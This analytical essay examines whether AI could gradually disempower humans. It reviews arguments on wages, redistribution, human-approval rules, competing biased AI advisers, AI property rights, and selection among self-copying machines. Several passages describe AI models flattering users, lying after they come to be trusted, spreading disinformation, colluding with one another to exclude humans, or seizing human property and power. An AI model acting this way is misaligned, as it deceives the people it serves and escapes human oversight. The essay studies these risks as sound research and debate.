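In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages and that states may neglect them, but he doubts that all humans would lose power. If AI systems can't earn or own anything, the people who own them receive all the income they produce. If AI systems can earn, competition among such easily copied workers should push their pay down to their running costs, and governments can tax whatever is left. Presidents and company heads would still hold their offices, and could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control.

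Davidson thinks the argument works only if AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its users don't want, or if power is concentrated among a few people. He guesses that well-aligned AI leaving every human powerless is about ten times less likely than either danger.

This offers most people limited comfort. The richest 10% of American households own close to 90% of household-held shares. Someone with no shares and no job has lost her economic leverage whether a billionaire or a machine controls the economy. She may still be better off with the billionaire, who might care about her, but she would be relying on that concern because he would no longer need her.

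Redistribution could give an income to workers whom AI replaces, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who live on state payments would depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. People who live on dividends are in a similar position, because they need courts and police to keep protecting their property and, unlike workers, can't replace what they lose by earning more.

David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, gave historical examples to Rob Wiblin in August 2025. English landowners had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He also said that English kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. The kings are a poor example of a gradual and peaceful loss of control, since Parliament had Charles I beheaded and James II fled an invading army. The landowners fit better,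 though many of them stayed rich for generations.

Votes may protect people better than property does, because everyone gets one. Retired people produce little, but parties court them. This is good evidence that people don't need to be economically useful to have political leverage. But it isn't a full test, because states with many pensioners still need workers, and those workers expect to retire.

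Hadshar doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish elections. She imagines biased AI systems helping parties choose candidates the big technology companies like. The candidates then compete to offer the most generous state payments, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. In this scenario, rivalry for votes would still raise voters' incomes, but voters would have little say in the decisions that determine whether the payments continue.

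Duvenaud is more pessimistic. He thinks that if 30 or 40 percent of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, governments would restrict protest to survive. They would also have less reason to let people move freely, since nobody would need to get to work.

Davidson's hope also depends on leaders cooperating before competition makes them lose control. He points out that only a few countries and companies lead in AI and that they deal with each other repeatedly. Petrol stations can keep prices high without an agreement under the same conditions, but a secret AI project is much harder for rivals to see than a petrol station's prices. Duvenaud doubts that the leaders would hold back, and notes that people have often seen a disaster such as a world war coming and failed to stop it.

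### Worth trading with, but too poor to live

Some economists expect people to keep earning a living even when AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can solve 100 engineering problems or repair 50 server racks in a day, while a person can solve one problem or repair five racks. For each rack repaired, the AI system gives up solving two problems, but the person gives up only a fifth of a problem. Because she gives up less, she has a comparative advantage in repairs, and both sides gain if she does the repairs and the AI system solves problems.

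But her five repairs save only a tenth of the AI system's day, so an employer will pay her at most a tenth of what it costs to rent the system for the day.

| | AI systems scarce | AI systems plentiful | AI systems and land both scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for an AI system per day | $1,000 | $200 | $1,000 |
| What she could earn by solving problems | $10 | $2 | $10 |
| Most an employer would pay for her repairs | $100 | $20 | $100 |
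| Her daily cost of living | $40 | $40 | $150 |
| What she has left at best | $60 | −$20 | −$50 |

In the middle column, a wage of $19 a day saves the employer a dollar and pays her $17 more than solving problems would. Both gain, but she can't live on that wage. In the last column, her wage is as high as in the first, but AI companies have bid up the price of the land that grows her food.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this point with a standard formula for output:

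Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1.

Here A is technology, L is labour, whether human or AI, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land. The wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If labour and capital both double while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by 2⁻ᶜ. With c = 0.1, each doubling cuts wages by about 7 percent, and ten doublings cut them in half, unless technology improves enough to offset this.

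Barnett thinks that faster invention could raise wages for many years, but that technology must eventually approach physical limits. In January 2025, he guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He stressed that people might still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

Optimists reply that computing may stay scarce. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that an AI system, like a highly skilled worker, can't do everything at once. The economist Noah Smith observes in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion) that people have so far found new tasks faster than machines have taken over old ones. If the optimists are right, the world stays in the first column. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees that there will be enough jobs for everyone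 who wants one, or that those jobs will pay enough.

Whether AI systems would depend on humans also depends on what the systems are short of. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI system that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it gains by paying people to look after its servers, because people don't use up chips by staying alive. If it is short of energy, people use up energy it needs, so it would do better to maintain its own servers, take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

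### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein hope that trade would give AI systems with goals of their own a reason not to attack people. In their model, humans and an AI system get 3,000 points each if they leave each other alone and 1,000 each if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

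Now suppose the law lets them make contracts that courts enforce. Each trade earns each side 3 points, and they can trade repeatedly, but an attack ends the trading for good. After 1,667 trades each side has more than 5,000 points, which is more than it would gain from even a successful surprise attack.

The model shows that trade can make peace worthwhile, but peace needs several other things to hold:

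- **Trust.** If one side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing.
- **Patience.** Salib and Goldstein say that valuing later points less would generally just mean more trades. That is true only up to a point. With a discount factor of δ per trade, endless trading is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. For someone who values next year's points at 95 percent of this year's, a trade every day is enough, but a trade every week isn't.
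- **A long future for trade.** An AI system that expected people to become useless after 500 more trades would gain 1,500 points from peace and 5,000 from an attack.

The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from trade between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. The difference in power between those groups was far smaller than the difference there might be between an advanced AI system and people.

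The history of horses shows the danger of counting on trade to last. Lowenstein argues that neither trade nor competition between AI systems is likely to save people, because keeping a creature alive takes resources that could be used for something else, such as the land that once grew feed for horses. An AI system that wanted farmland for its own purposes could leave people too little to live on without disliking them.

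But people, unlike horses, own the land that feeds them, can vote, and have warning. The comparison therefore helps predict what might happen to people if they lost their property and political power, but is little help in predicting whether they will lose them.

### Keeping people necessary on purpose

Governments could try to keep AI dependent on people, for instance by requiring human approval for important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose such rules, along with limits on what AI systems may own, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. Companies gain more from getting around a rule when it is expensive to follow.

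Suppose a bank's AI system makes 1,000 loan decisions a day and the law requires an employee to approve each one. One employee can properly review 40 a day. The bank can hire 24 more people, or it can have the one employee approve all 1,000, at about 29 seconds each. If a rival bank chooses the cheaper option, the first bank will find it hard to avoid doing the same. Both banks would still need a human signature, but the person signing would have no real control.

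The employee also gains no leverage if the bank can replace her for saying no. The law would have to give approvers enough time and protect them from dismissal, as many countries protect judges. If the law bound every bank and inspectors enforced it, no bank would lose customers by obeying, just as neither baker loses when both must buy the cleaner oven.

No government can bind its foreign rivals in this way. How long a country keeps the rule may therefore depend on how much the rule slows its growth. If approval slows growth from 12 to 10 percent a year, a rival without the rule will pull ahead by about 43 percent in 20 years. If it slows growth from 10 to 5 percent, the rival's economy will end up two and a half times as large. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight repeatedly and then drop it because of such pressures.

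An international agreement would ease the pressure if countries could verify each other's compliance. The arms-control paper calls for protecting human authority over weapons and argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, and it wants any pause to be verifiable. A company in a race can sensibly support a limit that binds all its rivals even if it wouldn't stop alone.

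Physical dependence would be easier to check than approval. An inspector can more easily see whether a chip factory needs human technicians than whether a bank employee thought about a loan before approving it. But the demand for chips is so strong that a ban on fully automatic factories would be expensive. Salib and Goldstein mention another possibility, a system that would destroy resources that AI values if AI took over. That would give people leverage through the harm they could do, and an accident could be catastrophic.

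Davidson objects to keeping people in charge for its own sake. If AI systems are well aligned and make better decisions, requiring human approval could worsen government and delay cures. He also suggests leaving most of this work until the problem appears, because a gradual loss of power would give people time to understand it and AI to help them respond. But people may have less leverage by then. A law that protects workers' or voters' power is easier to pass while governments still need their taxes and companies still need their labor.

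## Would rival AI systems compete for human favour or settle without humans?

People still decide which medicines to prescribe, which software to buy and which laws to pass. As long as they do, AI systems with goals of their own have to compete for human support to achieve them. If those systems could act without human approval, they would only need to reach agreement with one another.

### A doctor with two biased advisers

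*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the best formal case for optimism. It models a user who takes advice from several AI systems, none of which has exactly the goals she wants. In the main example, the user is a doctor, and each system's goals include selling one company's drugs as well as helping her patients recover.

Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and two equally common illnesses that the doctor can't tell apart. The right drug is worth 8 points to a patient and the wrong one 4. Each model's score is the benefit to the patient, plus 6 points if the doctor prescribes its company's drug.

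| Illness and prescription | Benefit to patient | Model A's score | Model B's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness 1, drug A (right) | 8 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Illness 1, drug B (wrong) | 4 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Illness 2, drug A (wrong) | 4 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Illness 2, drug B (right) | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |

Model A prefers drug A for both illnesses, so if it is the only adviser, it recommends drug A every time. The doctor learns nothing, and her patients average 6 points.

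Model B now joins the example. If it stays silent and she goes on prescribing drug A, it averages 6 points. If it tells her which illness each patient has, she prescribes the right drug, her patients average 8, and model B averages 11, so it tells her. Model A's average falls from 12 to 11, but it can't make her forget what she has learned.

This works because the two biases cancel, so the average score in the last column is always 3 points above the benefit to the patient. If patients are getting less than they could, the models' average is below 11, and at least one model would gain by telling the doctor the truth.

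### The general result

In the full game, each developer first fixes how its model will behave. The user sees how all the models behave and decides how to question them. She then faces a case, talks to the models and acts. The result holds if some mixture of the models' goals comes close to hers:

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε.

Here u is what an outcome is worth to her, and U₁, U₂ and so on are what it is worth to each model. The weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1, c is any constant (−3 for the doctor), and ε is the largest error. No single model has to share her goals.

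Collina and colleagues prove three main results about the equilibria of this game:

- If a perfectly aligned model could teach the user her best action, she does at least as well with the biased models as with that one, less 2ε.
- If an aligned model could teach her only roughly what each action is worth, she still does nearly as well as if she knew everything the models know. She has to report her beliefs honestly and choose better-looking actions more often, but not always. What she knows must also overlap with what the models know.
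- If she tests every model and then uses only the best one, the 2ε guarantee holds without any assumption about how much an aligned model could teach her.

The second guarantee is weak in practice. The formula requires about 60 trillion rounds of conversation for estimates within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with two possible actions and a 10 percent chance of failure. Real conversations may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

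Collina and colleagues tested the main condition by having a language model judge 1,000 moral scenarios as an everyday person would. They then gave it 100 rephrased versions of the instructions to simulate 100 imperfect attempts to copy that person. The best weighted mixture of these copies had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single copy. The reduction was more than 70 percent when the target was film ratings by real people. Mixtures of nine models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than any one model did.

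These tests measured average error, but the theorems assume a limit on the worst error among the outcomes that matter. In the moral test, the "human" and its imperfect copies were the same language model with different instructions, so the results are weak evidence about the errors that models from different companies make.

In small simulated markets with up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted. In most of them, adding just a second adviser made a large difference.

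### Biases that don't cancel

Suppose rest is worth 10 points to some patients, while either drug is worth 8. Rest earns neither company anything, so both models score it at 10. If the doctor splits these patients between the two drugs, each model averages 11. Neither model would raise its score by mentioning rest, and each patient loses 2 points.

The best constant is now −1.5, which leaves an error of 1.5 points, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 3 points. A third drug company would not help the user, because it would also gain nothing from rest. Adding rivals helps her only if their biases differ from those of the existing ones.

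Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition would be met if enough developers aimed at the user's goals and their errors were random. By their formula, with ten possible actions and ten states of the world, about 415 independent models would be enough to give a 95 percent chance that the simple average of their goals is within 0.1 of the user's. Far fewer companies build leading models, and they train them on much of the same text. The blog post *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) calls it "wildly optimistic" to expect such errors to be mostly uncorrelated.

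The same condition determines whether collusion would hurt the doctor. The two drug models can't raise their combined score by misleading her about the two illnesses, so they gain nothing from colluding to do so. Pricing agents, by contrast, can collude to keep prices high, which benefits all the sellers at the customer's expense.

### When the other assumptions fail

In the model, an AI system can affect the world only by changing the doctor's decisions. If each system could instead send prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, system A would send drug A to every patient it reached first, system B would do the same with drug B, and neither would gain by telling the doctor anything. The systems would still compete, but their rivalry would no longer inform her.

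The models must also keep behaving as they did when the doctor assessed them. Suppose model B can change after she starts to rely on it. For a patient with illness 1, it scores 8 if it tells her the truth and 10 if she prescribes drug B, so it starts to lie. If she expects this, she won't trust it in the first place, and she loses the benefit of a second adviser. Collina and colleagues assume that a model stays fixed after release, but accept that this assumption will fit less well as AI agents remember more and change over time.

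Developers also have to take account of their rivals. In another of the paper's examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. A correct verdict is worth 2 points to her and a wrong one 1. The lawyers' goals add up exactly to hers, but each prepares as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor tells her nothing, because she would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent client innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, the largest share at which she will still acquit.

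She averages 5/3 points when she could have had 2, and she would get the same 5/3 by convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer. If the prosecutor knew about the defence lawyer, he would reveal the truth, because doing so would double his score from 2/3 to 4/3.

The user must also be able to tell which model serves her best. If she rewards models that please her, their developers will compete to please her, and there is growing evidence that this happens. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and concluded that this had probably made the model more likely to flatter them. Users had seemed to like the new version in trials before its release.

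In a 2026 *Science* study, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted that model more and were more eager to use it again.

Batu El and James Zou tested the effect of competition in 2025 by training language models to win over simulated customers and voters. Sales rose by 6.3 percent, but deceptive marketing rose by 14 percent. A 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The audiences were also language models, so real people might be easier or harder to fool. Rivalry improved what the audience could see, as it did with the hotels that competed on the room price and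 hid the cost of extras.

### Would AI systems respect human property?

People might be safe even if AI systems wanted nothing from them. AI systems that owned property would need rules against stealing from one another, and those rules might protect people too.

Hanson (2009) made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, where he compared choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and needn't share the locals' values, but she needs them to respect her property. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that an AI system that wanted people to be happy would be far better for them than one that only traded with them. Hanson's proposal is therefore most useful if nobody can reliably build such a system.

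In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), Hanson explained why the stronger might obey the law. In his example, short people don't kill all the tall people because blond people might be next, and nobody knows where the killing would end. The first such attack makes the next one easier to organise, so everyone has a reason to prevent it. Hanson expected this incentive to protect groups best when they are well integrated, since they would hear of a plot early and their loss would disrupt many other people's lives.

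Assadi developed the argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. Alaska has about $1 trillion of property, and the other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then fear for their own property and stop investing. In a February 2026 interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he cites Soviet Russia, where industrial output fell by about 80 percent after the government seized most factories and land. Civil war also contributed to the fall.

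Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights assumes that AI systems would want to hire people. Assadi's case doesn't need that assumption, because people could live entirely on rent and dividends. He would let AI systems earn wages and own property so that they, too, had something to lose. Wages might also encourage companies to solve alignment, because a company could recover its training costs only from an AI system that wanted to pay it back. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, pointed out that a company able to instil that wish could probably make the AI system safe without giving it property.

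The effect of a precedent depends on how much fear it causes. Suppose AI systems produce 100 coins a year, people own property worth 50 coins, and stealing it costs nothing. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the AI systems' output is worth 2,000 coins to them. If the theft made them so nervous about their own property that output fell permanently by 3 percent, they would lose 60 coins to gain 50, so they would leave people alone. If output fell by only 1 percent, they would lose 20 coins to gain 50, so they would take the property.

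Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that an AI system that saw another take people's property would have almost no fear for its own. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen concludes that he will rob his neighbours. AI systems could respect one another's property and ignore people's without inconsistency. They would all gain from that rule, since respecting people's property too would leave much of the Earth to owners who can't defend it.

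Filan put a similar objection to Assadi: AI systems could agree to take property only from owners who do nothing useful. Assadi answered that AI systems would also become obsolete as better ones replaced them, so such a rule would eventually threaten them too. Weaker AI systems might strike, or destroy the computers they run on, before the strongest took their property. This answer depends on AI systems expecting to become obsolete. Filan thinks AI systems may be easier to upgrade than people, in which case they could remain useful after people had stopped being so.

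Filan also asked why people keep eating pigs if the strong fear setting a bad example. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect anyone's right to life, and that few people have yet considered what AI systems might learn from how people treat animals.

### Whose property survived conquest?

Assadi stresses that conquerors have rarely taken everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their land under British rule and lost it in 1948, after India became independent. In a famous story, Mongol leaders planned to kill the Chinese and turn their fields into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead.

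Most of these conquerors needed the people they spared. Spain had few officials in Mexico and relied on local nobles to collect tribute, while Tlaxcala had supplied much of the army that defeated the Aztecs. The Mongols needed farmers alive to tax them. These cases are good evidence that being needed can protect a conquered people's property, but they tell us little about AI systems that don't need anyone.

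Hyderabad's history gives more support to the idea that precedents matter. In the 1840s and 1850s the East India Company, which then ruled much of India, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir. In 1856 it also annexed the large state of Awadh. Anger at these annexations helped cause the rebellion of 1857. Britain then promised to respect the remaining princes' rights and mostly stopped annexing their states. But those princes had soldiers, and Britain wanted their help in ruling India.

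The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted the settlers' farming methods and a similar form of government, yet Georgia gave their land to white settlers. Assadi considers the seizure irrational, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and fought costly wars. But the white Georgians who received the land had little reason to fear for their own farms, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the strong can rob outsiders and still trust one another.

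Even people inside the same legal system can lose their property. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, to leave their homes. Many had to sell farms and businesses for far less than they were worth. Other Americans kept investing, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which total dispossession could have made sense for the conquerors. Its people had lived apart from mainland Australia for about 12,000 years, and British settlers found no central authority to negotiate with. The settlers killed many of them, and the colonial government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most died. Aboriginal Tasmanians still live on Flinders Island and elsewhere in Tasmania, and many are descended from women who lived with seal hunters.

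Assadi concludes that people would be in most danger if a powerful society of AI systems appeared suddenly, and safer if AI systems joined human society gradually. That is reasonable, but the Cherokee and Japanese American cases show that years of living under shared rules may not be enough to protect the weaker group. In both cases, the stronger group could easily tell its own members from everyone else.

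Assadi's modern example is Amazon, which doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach even though he could never understand its corporate structure. But police and courts would stop Amazon if it tried. If AI systems ran the police and courts, the ice cream seller's safety would depend on those systems' goals.

The rule might also collapse if a few AI systems stole from humans. Filan supposed that each system had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some human property. If 200 such systems acted independently, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would do so, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi replied that AI systems might police one another. He puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 5 to 10 percent even if AI systems have property rights, and thinks it might be twice as high if they don't.

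### Could AI systems make deals that leave people out?

Rivals often fail to reach a deal because each knows something the other doesn't. Suppose two AI systems could fight over 100 computer chips, and the fight would destroy 20. The first thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning the remaining 80, so it won't accept a deal that gives it fewer than 56. The second gives itself a 60 percent chance and wants at least 48. Together they want 104 chips, more than the 100 they have to divide, so they fight.

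Now suppose they inspect each other and agree that the first has a 60 percent chance of winning. The first then needs only 48 chips to match what it expects from fighting, and the second needs 32. They can divide the remaining 20 so that both do better than by fighting.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems may be able to inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves to be easier to trust. Two systems could also build a third to act for both. People would struggle to join such deals, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

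Assadi agrees that AI systems will probably cooperate better than people do, but doubts that their disagreements will disappear. Each may have to reveal an advantage to prove it has one, and may later break a promise if nothing binds it to keep it. Today's AI systems don't understand even their own inner workings, so sharing them wouldn't guarantee that the systems would keep their promises. If two parties built a system together to enforce their agreement, one could hide a flaw in it, or might lack the skill to find a flaw that the other had hidden.

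These are good reasons to doubt that AI systems would act as one. But people could be in danger long before that point, because robbing them requires only enough trust among the strongest few. In the earlier example, AI systems left people's 50 coins alone because they feared the precedent would cost them 60. If inspection cut that cost to 6 coins, robbery would be profitable, even if the AI systems still distrusted one another about much else.

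*Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, expresses the hope that many different AI systems would check one another, as Madison hoped officials would. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* argues in reply that AI systems might check one another and still treat people as an unchecked government would. People could then be in a position like that of cats, which get food and medical care from humans but have no say in whether humans spay them.

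According to the post, proposals by the AI researcher Eric Drexler are more promising. He would use a variety of AI systems, with some suggesting answers and others criticising them. Each would get only the information it needs and remember nothing from earlier tasks. Without memory, a system can't reward a partner for past silence or punish it for speaking up, so collusion would be harder to sustain. The post gives this approach a 50 percent chance of buying enough time to find something more stable, but raises the concern that ordinary software developers won't bother with the extra work.

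### Selection among AI-run firms

People could lose out even if no AI system broke the law or made a pact against them. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) show how this could happen by modelling an economy in which firms compete, people own everything, and machines make both consumer goods and new machines.

Each machine runs software that sets how many copies of itself it makes before it makes consumer goods, and every copy inherits that software. Machines wear out with use, so in the best arrangement each makes exactly one copy and uses the rest of its output for people. Then a small software error creates a machine that makes slightly more copies.

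If buyers can see exactly how every machine is programmed, the market can stop the error from spreading. The price of a machine that makes too many copies falls to zero, so its owner no longer gains by giving it the electricity to make them.

Now suppose buyers see only an imperfect signal of how many copies a machine made. The signal is never off by more than 10 percent of a normal machine's output, and small errors are more likely than large ones. Buyers reject a machine's copies only if its signal is higher than a normal machine's could be.

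A machine that makes 5 percent too many copies is detected about 12.5 percent of the time. It leaves 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 copies on average, so its line dies out. A machine that makes 1 percent too many is detected only 0.5 percent of the time. It leaves 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 copies on average, so its line grows a thousandfold in about 1,400 generations.

More accurate signals don't solve the problem, because a smaller deviation can still go undetected. Ely and Szentes prove that unless buyers can see the software perfectly, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing. People still own the electricity and decide how much each machine gets, so the property rights that Assadi relies on remain intact. But the price of electricity falls to zero, so people earn nothing from owning it.

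Such an extreme result depends on the strong assumptions that copies inherit every error, people can't change the software, and no government limits how much electricity goes into making machines. A company could stop errors from building up by installing software from a checked original instead of letting machines copy themselves. The danger is greater where AI systems help to train successors that nobody can fully check.

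In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich criticise the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's broader argument that natural selection would give AI systems drives for survival and dominance. They reply that some evolutionary processes are much more Darwinian than others, so selection alone doesn't show that AI systems will develop these drives. Boudry returned to the subject in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). *AI and Evolution* adds that groups of altruistic AI systems can outcompete selfish groups if they can recognise selfish members and keep them out. As in Ely and Szentes's model, much then depends on how well anyone can tell what an AI system will do.

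The outcome also depends on who can read AI systems' inner workings. If people could, they could refuse to run the systems that favoured their own kind. If only AI systems could read one another, they would find it easier to make deals without people.

### What evidence would change minds?

Collina and colleagues' optimism would be better supported if models from different companies made different mistakes. Researchers could test this on decisions with known right answers, especially ones where the truth would cost every AI company money, as the advice to rest did for both drug companies. They would also need to measure whether users make better decisions as more models compete, since users might give higher ratings to models that flatter them more.

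An experiment could test part of the disagreement between Assadi and Yudkowsky and Soares. Researchers could give AI agents money to invest with one another, then let some see a partner rob a person and others see a partner rob an AI agent. Equal withdrawals in both cases would support Assadi, while withdrawals only after the robbery of an AI agent would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Today's models learned from human writing and may reflect human attitudes to theft, so the experiment would be worth repeating with each new generation.

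Researchers could also plant hidden flaws in AI systems and compare how well AI inspectors and people with the best available tools find them. If the AI inspectors usually failed, Assadi's doubts about AI treaties would look stronger. If they found flaws that people missed, people would have more reason to fear AI deals that excluded humans.

The most useful evidence on the selection model would come from companies that use AI systems to train new ones. These companies could give one model a slight preference for its own successors and measure that preference over several generations. Ely and Szentes's warning would matter less if ordinary checks removed the preference, and much more if the preference survived or grew.
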